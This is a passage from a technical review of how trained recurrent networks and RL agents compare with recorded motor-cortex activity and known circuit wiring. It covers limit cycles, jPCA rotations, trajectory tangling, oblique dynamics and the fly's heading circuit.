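The negative exponents are some evidence against an internal oscillator, because a free-running limit cycle usually has a largest exponent of zero. A clearly negative exponent suggests that the input keeps correcting the phase. But a network that updates in discrete steps can also have a negative exponent if its own cycle locks to a whole number of steps.

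Li and colleagues argue that the cycles are more than a passive response to resets. The observations repeat only because the agent repeats its actions, so a lasting cycle has to produce the very actions that lead to its own observations. They tested for this as follows:

1. Record the observations and actions from one episode of an agent that has settled on a route.
2. Start the network from 100,000 random hidden states.
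3. Feed the recorded observations to all these copies repeatedly for 1,000 steps.
4. Keep each copy whose hidden state returns to the same point after another full period.
5. Of these, keep only the copies that would choose the recorded action at every step.

Most of the stable loops failed the last step. Li and colleagues call these failures "ghost orbits", because they persist only while the experimenter replays the observations. In the real maze, the actions they produce would take the agent somewhere else and change the observations. The loops that passed formed tight, isolated clusters.

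If the environment is deterministic, a cycle that passes the test can reproduce its own observations indefinitely. The test therefore shows that the agent and environment can sustain the cycle together, and that periodic input alone is not enough. Li and colleagues also report that only trained networks had such cycles, but this comparison is less informative because the recorded actions came from the trained agent. At least one of that agent's cycles was almost certain to match those actions, while an untrained network would be very unlikely to choose them.

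The ghost orbits also show that the network retains some memory of its starting state. Given the same observations, copies started in different states ended up in many different loops. If all of state space were contracting, they would all have ended up in the same one. Plausibly, the repeating input provides the rhythm, while the hidden state determines which loop the network follows and therefore which route the agent takes. Holding the observation constant would show whether any of the rhythm comes from the network itself.

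All these results come from episodic tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that agents in continuous tasks may use fixed points or chaotic attractors instead, but they have not tested this. If periodic input causes the cycles, they should weaken when observations stop repeating. Results from two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, fit this prediction. These games contain enemies, projectiles or prey that the agent does not fully control. Perturbing the hidden state often led to long detours before it approached a stable pattern, though in some levels it still partly settled again.

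A walking robot's hidden state could still cycle in a continuous task, because each stride repeats much of the last. To test whether the cycles come from the resets or the movements, researchers could vary when episodes end or remove the resets, and check whether the period of the hidden state follows the resets, the movements or neither.

### Finding the route in the hidden state

Li and colleagues also compared the loops with the paths that the agents took. They turned each path into an image in which brightness fell with distance from the path, and represented each loop by its average hidden state. They then reduced both sets of data with PCA and aligned them with canonical correlation analysis. In every setting they tested, the correlations were above 0.7 in all ten dimensions examined.

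Similar paths also had loops that lay close together. The distances between paths and the distances between loops had a correlation of 0.95 for Mamba in the mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper, and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. Averaging each loop into a single point discards its shape and direction, so these results describe only where the loops are.

The control used 10,000 artificial trajectories built from random hidden states, each adjusted to produce the correct action. Their correlations with the paths fell sharply after three dimensions, so correct actions alone cannot explain the match. But random states contain no trace of earlier observations. An untrained recurrent network receiving the agent's observations would be a stricter control, because different routes would leave different traces in its hidden state even without learning.

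Li and colleagues obtained causal evidence from a GRU agent trained on mazes with evolution strategies. They took a hidden state from a settled loop and injected it into the agent at the start of a run. They then randomised different parts of that state and measured how long the agent took to settle on the best route.

| Starting hidden state | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| No memory of the maze | about 250 steps |
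| Complete state from a settled loop | about 50 steps |
| Best-aligned dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Best-aligned dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The dimensions that aligned best with the paths therefore contained the information the agent needed to skip its search, and the remaining dimensions could not replace them. This is much stronger evidence than the correlations alone, although it covers only one architecture and one task. It also does not show that the agent needs a cycle to store the route, because the researchers injected a single state, and a network that stored the route at a fixed point could pass the same test.

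### A robot arm with artificial muscles

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a flexible robot arm with 12 artificial muscles. Each muscle is made of polymer fibres that contract when an electric current heats them. The fibres have a conductive coating whose resistance changes with the muscle's length, so each muscle also serves as a length sensor. Other sensors measure the joint angles, and cameras track the tip of the arm.

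The controller passes its inputs through a linear layer, a layer of 512 LSTM units and an output layer that sets the 12 currents. The researchers trained it in simulation with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward penalised distance from the target and heavy use of current, and included a bonus for getting within 2 millimetres. They also varied the properties of the simulated muscles so that the controller would not rely on exact values. With camera feedback, the controller worked on the physical arm without further training. Its mean error was below 5 millimetres, even when the researchers disabled up to three muscles.

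Applying jPCA to the first 30 principal components of the LSTM activity showed that the hidden state rotated consistently during both straight reaches and circular movements. A rotational model fitted this activity significantly better than it fitted tensor maximum entropy surrogates, which keep the covariances but not the order in which units peak. The rotations appeared in the recurrent layer but not in the input layer or the muscle commands. Smoothness and simple correlations are therefore unlikely to explain them, but delayed copies of sensor signals could still contribute.

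The researchers also trained a feedforward controller. Its activity rotated more weakly and less coherently, which suggests that recurrence strengthens the rotation. But any rotation in a feedforward network must come from its changing inputs, which depend partly on the arm's movement. The feedforward controller also reached less accurately, so its arm moved differently and sent back different sensor readings. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the recurrent connections. The replay test described earlier, run with and without those connections, would measure that effect more directly.

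Rotations were similar in simulation and on the physical arm, so Chen, Tao and colleagues infer that sensor delays and noise do not influence the rotations. Feedback itself could still influence them, because both arms send sensor readings back to the controller. With more types of feedback, however, the recurrent activity settled faster and at a lower level, while the muscles used about the same amount of energy.

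To find out what the rotation does, the researchers held the LSTM layer for 60 steps at the pattern corresponding to the first axis of the jPCA plane and let the output layer move the arm. The arm tended to move at right angles to the direction of the reach. They propose that the rotation makes sideways corrections to the path.

A tendency towards 90 degrees is partly expected by chance, because in three dimensions half of all random directions lie within 30 degrees of perpendicular to any given line. But the result was not inevitable, since the angle was much farther from 90 degrees in a version of the arm with only three control channels. The test also holds a pattern constant, so the pattern does not rotate, and the test shows the effect of one axis on the muscles, not the effect of the rotation.

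### Does the rotation control the arm?

Chen, Tao and colleagues next compared the rotational subspace with an "output-potent" subspace. They defined the output-potent directions as those that best predict the remaining error between the arm's tip and its target, rather than those with the largest direct effect on the muscles. These directions explained 80–90% of the target-related signal, while the rotational subspace explained less than 15%. The angles between the two subspaces were 60 to 80 degrees.

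The high figure is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the output-potent directions to predict that error. The low figure is more informative, because it means that the most prominent rotation in the plot contains little information about where the arm still has to go. The rotation could help with corrections or stability, as the researchers suggest, or it could be mostly a by-product of other activity.

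They tested the importance of the rotation by pruning individual units. They scored each unit by multiplying its weight in the jPCA plane by how strongly its activity followed the phase of the rotation. They then disconnected the highest-scoring units and ran the controller without retraining it. The main text describes cutting the units' output connections, while the methods section describes cutting both input and output connections. Pruning these units increased reaching errors more than pruning random units did.

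The pruning shows that these units matter more for accurate reaching than randomly chosen ones, but it does not prove that the rotation matters, because the same units also carry other signals. The score also favours highly active units, and random units may be less active or have weaker effects on the muscles. A fairer control would prune units with similar activity and connection strengths but lower rotation scores. A better test would remove only the part of the hidden state in the rotational plane at each step, and compare the damage with that from removing the part in another plane with the same variance.

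In another analysis, the researchers fitted a linear model to the hidden states and found that removing its most important modes substantially worsened performance. These modes did not align strongly with the output-potent directions, which is some evidence that the controller relies on activity outside those directions that only later affects the output. This again does not show that rotation in particular matters.

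The change during training was abrupt: around episode 2,000, the arm began to reach its targets accurately, and stable rotations appeared in the LSTM layer. At about the same time, the layer's activity became less sparse, and its first two principal components began to explain more of the variance. The main direction of activity during the first 1.2 seconds of a reach also became nearly perpendicular to the main direction afterwards. A similar transition occurred across random seeds and combinations of sensors, though its exact timing varied.

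This timing links the rotation to accurate reaching but does not show which caused the other. Once the arm starts reaching its targets, the controller receives different observations, which could change its dynamics. The feedforward controllers also had an abrupt transition, despite their weaker rotations. Strong rotation is therefore not necessary for sudden improvement, although it may still help the recurrent controllers reach more accurately.

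### Decisions from noisy motion

Agents can also build up evidence before acting. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained agents to report whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. Some dots moved together while the others jumped at random, and the agent chose when to answer. Until it answered, its actions did not affect the dots, so changes in its hidden state reflected the stimulus and the network rather than feedback from its actions through the environment.

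The agents received the four most recent video frames, which passed through a convolutional layer and then 128 LSTM units. They learned from rewards using PPO. About 75% of the convolutional units responded in proportion to the current strength of motion. In 72.9% of the LSTM units, activity built up at a rate that depended on that strength, as expected from a network that adds up evidence over time. The trained agents answered correctly 93.3% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a hand-built model that used a single step of motion.

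A linear decoder could read the developing choice from the LSTM units. In some trials, the decoded choice switched sides before the agent answered. These changes were more common when the motion was weak, and they more often corrected a mistake than introduced one. Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents that answered by moving a simulated arm, which restored feedback from the body. Those agents sometimes changed direction partway through a reach, but the evidence that these changes corrected more mistakes than they introduced was weak (p = 0.048).

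Agents without recurrence showed a similar pattern of choices and response times and learned faster, but the activity of their units suggested a different method. Information about the choice appeared only at the last step before the answer, as if the agent had waited for one strong sample of motion. Accuracy and response times alone would not have revealed this difference. Noise during training also mattered, since recurrent agents trained only on noiseless motion did no better on average than the single-step model.

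The gradual build-up resembles movement along a line attractor, but Wispinski and colleagues did not search for fixed points. A network whose state slowly leaks back, or one whose state drifts towards a stable point for each answer, could produce similar activity in a short trial. Nudging the state along the decoder's axis partway through a trial, with the dots unchanged, could distinguish these possibilities, as it did for the three one-number rules.

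## Trained networks compared with recorded brain activity

The hidden states of several trained controllers, including the robot arm's, rotate much as the activity of monkey motor cortex does during reaching. How much this resemblance means depends on what researchers trained the network to do. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025) distinguishes data-driven models, which researchers fit to neural recordings, from task-driven models, which learn only to do what the animal did. Training rewards a data-driven model for matching the recordings, so a resemblance is expected. When a task-driven model resembles them without that reward, it suggests that the task and the training method favour certain dynamics.

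### Networks trained to produce muscle activity

Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, trained networks of 300 units to reproduce the muscle activity of two monkeys making 27 kinds of reach. The outputs matched seven muscle recordings in one monkey and eight in the other. During preparation, the network received six constant inputs that specified the reach and a "hold" signal that was the same for every reach. Both switched off shortly before the movement, so the network then had to generate the rise and fall of the muscle commands by itself.

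The researchers trained two versions for each monkey. In the regularised version, training penalised large weights, high firing rates and complicated dynamics. The other version had no penalties. Both reproduced the muscle activity equally well, with a normalised error of 7% for one monkey and 3% for the other. For the first monkey, jPCA gave these results:

| | Motor cortex | Regularised network | Unregularised network |
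|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the rotational fit | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Rotation frequencies (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Variance in the three planes | 45% | 50% | 41% |

They also used canonical correlation analysis to compare each model with the recorded neurons. The average of the first ten correlations was 0.74 for the regularised network and between 0.49 and 0.59 for the other models, which included the unregularised network, simulated neurons tuned to hand movement, and an untrained network that could not do the task. The 0.74 should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.5 rather than zero.

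The six constant inputs came from the monkeys' own neural activity during preparation, which builds in some resemblance before the movement starts. But the unregularised network received the same inputs, so they cannot explain why it matched the neural data less well. A more serious limitation is that the main comparison used only one network of each kind per monkey. Sussillo and colleagues found further support in copies of a network saved during training. In the second half of training, the muscle error had stopped falling and rose slightly, but the penalties kept simplifying the dynamics and the resemblance to motor cortex kept increasing.

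A fixed-point search found that the regularised network had a single fixed point once the inputs switched off. The state circled this point with a phase and amplitude that depended on the reach. The few modes that didn't decay quickly had time constants of roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds. The unregularised network had very many approximate fixed points.

This network also provides a check on jPCA, because the frequencies and main planes that jPCA found in the network's activity closely agreed with those calculated from its weights. The apparent rotation came from recurrent connections here, unlike in the simulations of delayed bumps.

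The regularised network also made much smaller errors when the researchers added noise to its preparatory inputs or randomly changed its weights. A brain would benefit from the same robustness, which may explain why it uses similar dynamics. This explanation does not require the penalties to resemble anything in evolution or learning.

### Why the network needs activity that muscles lack

*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* (2022) extends this approach to monkeys cycling at different speeds. Networks trained to produce the muscle activity predicted the organisation of the neural trajectories, and they accounted for single neurons better than the muscle activity itself did. The study explains the networks' solutions through "trajectory tangling", which is high when similar states move in different directions. The usual measure is

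Q(t) = max over t′ of |ẋ(t) − ẋ(t′)|² / (|x(t) − x(t′)|² + ε)

where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A system that follows one smooth rule without changing inputs should have low tangling. If two nearby states have to move in very different directions, a little noise can send the state along the wrong path.

For example, suppose two muscle commands follow sin t and sin 2t. Plotted against each other, they form a figure of eight. The path passes through the origin with velocity (1, 2) at t = 0 and with velocity (−1, 2) at t = π, so no fixed rule could produce it from the current values of the two commands alone. The squared difference in velocity is 4 and the distance is zero, so Q is at least 4/ε.

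Adding a third variable that follows cos t solves the problem. It is 1 at the first crossing and −1 at the second, so the squared distance between the two states is 4 and the ratio falls to about 1. This variable does not appear in muscle activity, but a network that generates the muscle commands still needs something like it. That would make both the network and a similar brain area look less like muscle activity.

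### Similar trajectories from different mechanisms

A trained network's activity can resemble recorded brain activity even if the network uses a different mechanism from the brain. For example, a network may receive a target's position and a go cue that stays on during the movement. Its input during the movement then differs from its input before the cue. Each input can have its own stable point, and the change of input moves the network's state from one to the other.

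If the cue is a brief pulse instead, the input then returns to its earlier value. The network must have two stable points under that input, one for waiting and one for the completed reach, and the pulse has to push the state across the boundary between them, as in the flip-flop task. In a projection, both networks can show a plateau followed by a fast sweep to a new state. Noisy inputs shift the end point in both, but only the pulse-cued network can fall back to waiting after a weak pulse.

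*Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) reports that a network's activation function biases which solution it learns. A convincing comparison with the brain should therefore test whether the resemblance persists across different activation functions, inputs and random starting weights.

### Weak rotations in grasping

If motor cortex controlled every movement the way the regularised network does, rotations should also appear when a monkey uses its hand. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) recorded from monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot brought objects towards one hand, in 35 combinations of shape and orientation. They analysed only the activity before contact and compared it with reaching data from two other monkeys.

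jPCA found clear rotations in reaching but weak or no rotations in grasping. An unconstrained linear model also fitted grasping much less well, so the activity did not simply follow a different linear pattern, such as decay. Changes to the smoothing, the time window, the number of neurons and the number of conditions did not remove the contrast.

Linear fits could miss nonlinear dynamics, so Suresh and colleagues also used LFADS, the recurrent model that infers firing rates on single trials. LFADS should help most when a population follows a consistent dynamical rule. It raised the R² for decoding reaching movements from 0.57 to 0.93, but it improved the decoding of grasping only a little, to an R² of at most 0.46.

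Tangling gave a similar result. Motor cortex activity was less tangled than arm movement during reaching, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as hand movement. It was also about as tangled during grasping as activity in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body.

These measures agree, so jPCA alone is unlikely to have created the contrast. But they all depend on small samples. The jPCA and tangling analyses used 58 motor cortex neurons from one monkey and 53 from the other, and the decoding analysis used 37 neurons. The hand movements involved more than 20 joint angles, compared with two coordinates for reaching.

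Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that grasping could have dynamics in more dimensions than they could measure, and missing dimensions can raise tangling. In the figure-of-eight example, failing to record the third variable would make the two crossings overlap again. Stronger or more disruptive inputs to motor cortex during grasping could also raise tangling. The study therefore shows that the simple dynamics of reaching do not describe these grasping recordings, but it does not rule out recurrent dynamics in grasping.

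### Rotations from sensory feedback

Rotations can also appear without recurrent connections. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) showed this with a simulated arm in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*. Their network had two layers, each with its own recurrent connections. It controlled six muscles and received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a 50-millisecond delay. The researchers trained it to reach for targets and to return the hand after a push, then trained other networks with all the recurrent connections removed.

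| Task | R² of rotational fit, with recurrent connections | R² without them | Fastest rotation, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after a push | 0.55 | 0.43 | 2.0 and 1.0 Hz |
| Reach to a target | 0.70 | 0.46 | 2.1 and 1.4 Hz |

All four rotational fits were significantly better than fits to tensor maximum entropy surrogates. The test therefore cannot be used to determine whether the rotations come from recurrent connections or from the loop through the arm.

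The movement of a limb can make feedback signals rotate. Suppose a push displaces a joint and the controller brings it back. The joint angle stays positive, while the velocity is first positive and then negative. With angle on the horizontal axis and velocity on the vertical axis, the state follows a clockwise path from the origin and back to it. A push in the opposite direction reverses both signs, but the path is still clockwise. Different pushes therefore produce rotations in the same direction before the network processes the signals.

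The same plot is a straight line when velocity is constant. Kalidindi and colleagues also trained a network to follow a target moving at constant speed, and its rotations almost disappeared. The frequencies fell to 0.18 and 0.08 cycles per second, and the rotational fit had an R² of only 0.13. The fit was still significantly better than for the surrogate data, so a small p-value does not mean that rotation describes most of the activity.

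The monkey recordings fit the feedback account in that activity also rotated outside motor cortex. After a push to the arm, the R² of the rotational fit was 0.41 for 553 motor cortex neurons and 0.49 for 219 neurons from somatosensory and parietal cortex. Activity in somatosensory cortex also rotated during reaching, with an average R² of 0.51 in two monkeys. Rotation therefore does not by itself indicate a pattern generator in motor cortex.

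However, R² in the push task fell from 0.55 to 0.20 when the network received the position and velocity of the hand instead of the joints. Starting from random weights that encouraged stronger internal dynamics raised it to 0.50. A modeller could therefore get strong or weak rotations from the same task by changing either the feedback coordinates or the initial weights.

Sani and Shanechi (2021) conclude in *Sensory feedback can give rise to neural rotations* that rotations in motor cortex may rely on feedback from the limb. The 2012 recordings showed that the rotation begins before the arm moves, so feedback cannot account for its start. Sussillo and colleagues add that sensory signals take at least another 25 milliseconds after movement begins to affect the cortex. Training also produced the same basic solution when they gave their network a filtered version of its own output as feedback,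 so explanations based on feedback and on internal dynamics can coexist.

*Extrinsic and intrinsic dynamics in movement intermittency* (2019) provides evidence for a rhythm inside the brain. The researchers recorded local field potentials, the combined electrical signals of nearby cells, in monkeys that tracked a target by applying force without moving the limb. Changing the feedback delay altered the timing of small corrections but not the rotational dynamics, which therefore cannot be explained by joint movement. The researchers suggest that the cortex was continuously estimating the state of the task from noisy signals.

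That result is hard to reconcile with rotations that depend entirely on feedback, although small changes in delay would be a weak test of that dependence. In the reaching networks of Kalidindi and colleagues, lengthening the delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds slowed the fastest rotation from 1.90 to 1.47 cycles per second with recurrent connections, and from 1.52 to 1.12 without them. In the push task, it slowed only from 1.60 to 1.42.

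### Input from the thalamus

Motor cortex receives sensory feedback and other inputs, and *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models* (2024) describes the role of these inputs before and during movement as an open question. They might only set the starting state, after which the cortex generates the movement nearly alone, or they might keep shaping its activity until the movement ends.

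Experiments that interfere with inputs test this more directly than a plot can. *Revisiting the "Paradox of Stereotaxic Surgery"* describes experiments in mice reaching with a paw. Researchers used light to silence the motor thalamus, a deep structure that sends signals to motor cortex, and this disrupted both the cortical trajectory and the reach. In other trials, they used light to activate the ends of thalamic fibres in the cortex at different rates:

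| Stimulation rate | Paw movement | Cortical trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pulses per second | disturbed by each pulse | smaller |
| 10 pulses per second | oscillated, like a tremor | rotation severely cut short |
| 40 pulses per second | severely limited | rotation severely cut short |

These interventions show that the cortex needs suitable thalamic input to complete a normal reach, but they don't show that the thalamus supplies the whole pattern of activity. A recurrent circuit may need a steady background input to keep its fixed point in the right place, and removing that input would disrupt a pattern that the circuit otherwise generates itself. Strong stimulation could also push the circuit's state out of its normal region. Different stimulation rates had different effects, which suggests that the timing of the input matters as well as its average strength.

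Part of the thalamic input to motor cortex may act like the hold signal in Sussillo and colleagues' network. *A cerebellar-thalamocortical pathway drives behavioral context-dependent movement initiation* (2021) studied a pathway from the cerebellum through the thalamus in mice. Without input from this pathway, activity in motor cortex changed too little to start the movement. Activating the pathway could trigger a learned push without the usual cue, but the same stimulation in another behavioural context produced highly variable movements. A general timing signal probably has to combine with inputs that specify the movement, much as the trained network combines a shared hold signal with inputs for each reach.

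Many trained networks leave out most of these connections. A network whose inputs stay constant after the go cue has to generate the rest of the movement internally, so finding internal dynamics in it doesn't show how much the brain relies on them rather than on changing inputs. A better comparison would be to train several networks that differ in their access to changing inputs, then disrupt those inputs at the same stage of the movement as in the animal.

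### Whether the largest activity drives the output

The most prominent activity may also have little direct effect on behaviour. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2024) examines this with networks whose output is a weighted sum of their units. If w contains the output weights and h is the hidden state, then the output is

z = w·h = ρ |w| |h|

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between w and h. Suppose the output must equal 1 and the hidden state has length 10. If the output weights have length 0.1, ρ must be 1, so the state has to point along the output weights. If they have length 2, ρ must be 0.05, so the state has to be nearly perpendicular to them.

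A network could in principle shorten the activity vector h instead of changing the angle between h and the output weights. The study shows that noise and the need for stable dynamics keep the activity from becoming very small, so the angle usually has to compensate. Dynamics are aligned when the leading principal components point along the output weights, and oblique when they are nearly perpendicular to them. Most of the activity in oblique networks is therefore in output-null directions.

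The researchers trained two networks to produce a clockwise or anticlockwise rotation on command. In the network with small output weights, the first two components reproduced the output with an R² of 0.99. In the network with large output weights, the first two components had an R² of only 0.005, and the researchers needed eight to exceed 0.9. The total activity had a similar number of dimensions in both networks, with 90% of the variance held by four components in the first network and five in the second.

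The leading activity reversed direction with the output in the aligned network, but turned the same way for both outputs in the oblique network. There, smaller components that rotated in opposite directions for the two outputs drove the output. Earlier recordings from monkeys cycling forwards and backwards resembled the oblique network, because the leading activity in motor cortex turned the same way while the muscle activity reversed. An analyst who plotted only the leading components might conclude that the direction of movement had little effect on the activity.

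The same pattern appeared in four other tasks. Training could change the output weights, but networks initialized with large output weights still ended up with much larger ones than networks initialized with small output weights. Common software initializes output weights to large values by default, so researchers can produce oblique dynamics without meaning to.

Aligned and oblique networks responded differently to perturbations. When the researchers pushed an aligned network along its output weights, the disturbance also changed its later activity. The same push caused a much larger immediate output error in the oblique network, but the network then recovered. Pushing the oblique network along its leading components caused lasting errors. The largest activity in an oblique network can therefore sustain the computation without directly setting the output.

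Large output weights would also amplify noise. During training, oblique networks develop negative feedback that suppresses noise along the output directions, leaving it weaker there than in random directions. In aligned networks, noise along the output directions is stronger than in random directions because the feedback that sustains the main activity also amplifies that noise.

### Alignment in recordings

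The study then compared recordings from motor cortex. For natural movements, the researchers estimated the output weights by predicting velocity from neural activity. They also included brain-computer interfaces, in which a monkey moves a cursor with its neural activity and the experimenter sets the output weights. The last column gives the number of components needed to predict velocity with an R² above 0.9, divided by the number needed to explain 90% of the neural variance.

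| Recordings | Correlation ρ | Relative number of components |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling, averaged over trials | 0.04–0.07 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Other arm movements, single trials | 0.13 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Brain-computer interfaces, single trials | 0.17–0.23 | 0.03–0.06 in the two largest data sets |

The recordings span a range of alignment instead of forming two clear groups. Those from brain-computer interfaces look the most aligned, but much of this alignment arises because experimenters usually choose output weights within the leading components. These data are therefore a useful check on the measure but weak evidence that the brain learned to align its dynamics.

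The correlations also depend on how many neurons researchers record. In a space of 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.1, so a value of 0.13 could be due to chance. With 1,000 dimensions, the typical chance value is about 0.03.

Averaging over trials also complicates the comparison, because noise in single trials spreads variance over many directions. Suppose velocity needs eight components, and averaging reduces the number that hold 90% of the variance from 50 to 10. The relative number would then rise from 0.16 (8/50) to 0.8 (8/10) without any change in how the brain controls the movement. Averaging could explain part of the gap between cycling and the other recordings, but it cannot explain the gap between the two groups of single-trial recordings.

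### Reinforcement learning and monkey recordings

Networks may also fail to match brain recordings because researchers train them with the wrong kind of signal. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025) used either supervised or reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks to control a simulated primate arm. They then compared the networks' activity with motor cortex recordings from monkeys making the same movements. Networks trained by reinforcement learning matched the recordings best in both geometry and dynamics.

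This match depended on giving the simulated arm realistic mechanical properties, so training with rewards was not enough by itself. When the movement was disturbed, the reward-trained networks also adapted over a short period in much the same way as monkeys did, while the supervised networks did not. This behavioural test strengthens the case for the reward-trained networks because it does not rely on a measure of neural similarity.

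A preprint of *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning* reports that "only" the reward-trained networks matched the recordings, while the 2025 conference version makes the weaker claim that they matched "best". The preprint also places the reward-trained networks at the "edge of chaos", where the largest Lyapunov exponent is close to zero, but line attractors and limit cycles also have a largest exponent close to zero.

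Rewards seem to be one of several ways to train networks whose dynamics resemble those of motor cortex. Sussillo and colleagues instead trained networks to reproduce recorded muscle activity, and obtained a close match when they penalised complicated dynamics. Their networks didn't control an arm, so this result doesn't directly contradict the finding that only reward-trained networks matched motor cortex.

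A fair test would give both training methods the same arm, inputs, penalties and amount of noise, and would compare networks that perform equally well. It should also vary the initial scale of the output weights, which can change the network's dominant activity patterns even when the task stays the same. If reinforcement learning kept its advantage, that would be evidence that the training signal caused it. Even then, a developing brain may not learn the way a reinforcement learning algorithm does.

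### Which differences could come from the recordings

Unrecorded neurons are one reason a model can fit recordings well and still get the dynamics wrong. Even tens of thousands of recorded neurons are a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, by Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, examines this problem for networks fitted to recordings.

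Two units are enough to illustrate it. Suppose the second unit holds a slowly fading memory and the first only copies it:

h₁(t+1) = h₂(t)
h₂(t+1) = 0.95h₂(t)

Suppose a researcher records only the first unit. After the first copy, its activity falls by 5% at every step. The rule h₁(t+1) = 0.95h₁(t) fits this perfectly, so the recorded unit appears to store the memory. But a small perturbation to the real first unit disappears after one step, because the next copy replaces the unit's activity. In the fitted model, about 60% of the perturbation remains after ten steps. Perturbing the real unit would therefore correct a mistake that more recordings of it would not.

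Canonical correlations measure the similarity between a network's activity and a brain's, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what detailed biological conclusions they can support. Researchers need to report a baseline, such as the untrained network in the muscle experiment, and check whether a model also predicts the response to an intervention.

Recordings from other animals provide another baseline. *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023) argues that members of a species produce similar behaviour through shared dynamics. The researchers compared the similarity between two animals doing the same task with the similarity between two related tasks in the same animal. They also trained recurrent networks on the monkeys' reaching task to test whether similar behaviour is enough to produce similar dynamics. A network that differs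 from one monkey no more than another monkey does would be a close match, even if its correlations were well below 1.

Shared dynamics would also help constrain models. Oblique networks trained on the same task tend to differ more from one another than aligned networks do, especially in the cycling task. If the motor cortex of different monkeys has oblique but very similar dynamics, the task alone probably does not explain the similarity. It might instead come from common anatomy or development, which ordinary trained networks lack.

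The best-supported difference between motor cortex and networks that run without input after a go cue is that motor cortex depends on continuing input, because the evidence comes from interventions in mice. The recorded difference between reaching and grasping is also fairly secure because several measures show it, but larger samples could change its explanation. Alignment is harder to compare between experiments because it depends on the number of neurons and on averaging. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning produces more brain-like dynamics than supervised learning, because researchers have not yet matched the other features of training.

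## Trained networks compared with circuits of known wiring

In the two-unit example from the previous section, a model that fitted one unit's activity perfectly put the memory in the wrong unit. A wiring diagram would have exposed the mistake, because the recorded unit has no connection to itself and only copies the other one. Connectomes, which map the connections between neurons, now allow checks like this in some circuits, especially in the fruit fly.

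### What random weights leave out

Training usually starts from a dense matrix of random weights, in which every unit connects to every other and can excite some targets while inhibiting others. Brain wiring is much sparser. The model in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections, about 0.07% of the possible pairs. A biological neuron also tends to have the same effect, excitatory or inhibitory, on all its targets. Neurons fall into cell types with characteristic partners, and the same pattern of connections can repeat many times. In the fly model, 64 cell types recur across 721 columns, each handling a small patch of the visual field.

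A trained network has none of this structure unless researchers impose it. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares ordinary recurrent networks with versions that include features such as separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Some of these features improved predictions of what happens when an experimenter disturbs the circuit, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

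### The fly's compass

The fly's heading system is a good test case because researchers know both its activity and much of its wiring. Its compass neurons have branches in a ring-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body. Each neuron responds most strongly to one heading, and neighbours on the ring respond most strongly to neighbouring headings. At any moment the active neurons form a single bump, whose position on the ring represents the fly's heading.

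According to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, connections among the compass neurons probably sustain the bump, while two other cell types provide inhibition. One of them, Δ7, mainly suppresses the side of the ring opposite the bump. Many earlier models instead sustained the bump through a loop with another cell type, but the return connection in that loop is very weak in the connectome.

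A separate population moves the bump. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) recorded neurons that respond to a particular heading and only to turns in one direction. These "shift" neurons update the compass in darkness as follows:

1. The compass neurons pass the current heading to two sets of shift neurons, one for clockwise turns and one for anticlockwise turns.
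2. When the fly turns, the set for that direction becomes more active.
3. Its neurons excite compass neurons slightly farther around the ring, which pulls the bump that way.
4. When the turn ends, the two sets balance and the bump stays where it is.

### A continuous heading from a few neurons

The fly's compass ring has only 8 or 16 distinct positions, depending on how one counts. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman and colleagues list three failures expected of such a small ring. The bump of activity should drift to a few preferred headings when the fly stops, get stuck during slow turns, and speed up and slow down during fast ones. They imaged the compass neurons of ten flies walking on a ball in darkness. In several flies they found no sign of these failures, and the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds while the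 fly stood still.

They then worked out how a small ring could manage this. In their model, the connection between two neurons with preferred headings θⱼ and θₖ is

W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where J_I sets a uniform inhibition and J_E the strength of excitation between similar headings. Neurons below a threshold are silent, so only a few are active at once, and as long as the same ones stay active the network is linear. If J_E has exactly the right value, the linear rule for each active group has an eigenvalue of zero, and the group holds a short line attractor. As the bump moves, one neuron switches off at the same moment as another switches on, which joins these lines into a continuous ring. Four neurons are enough for this.

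With six neurons, the correct values of J_E are 12, 4 and 2.4. The table applies the formulas of Noorman and colleagues to values at and just below 4, with a neuronal time constant of 0.1 seconds.

| J_E | Drift near a stable heading | Slowest turn that keeps the bump moving |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | any speed |
| 3.96 | distance halves every 6.9 seconds | about 3 degrees per second |
| 3 | distance halves every 0.28 seconds | about 37 degrees per second |

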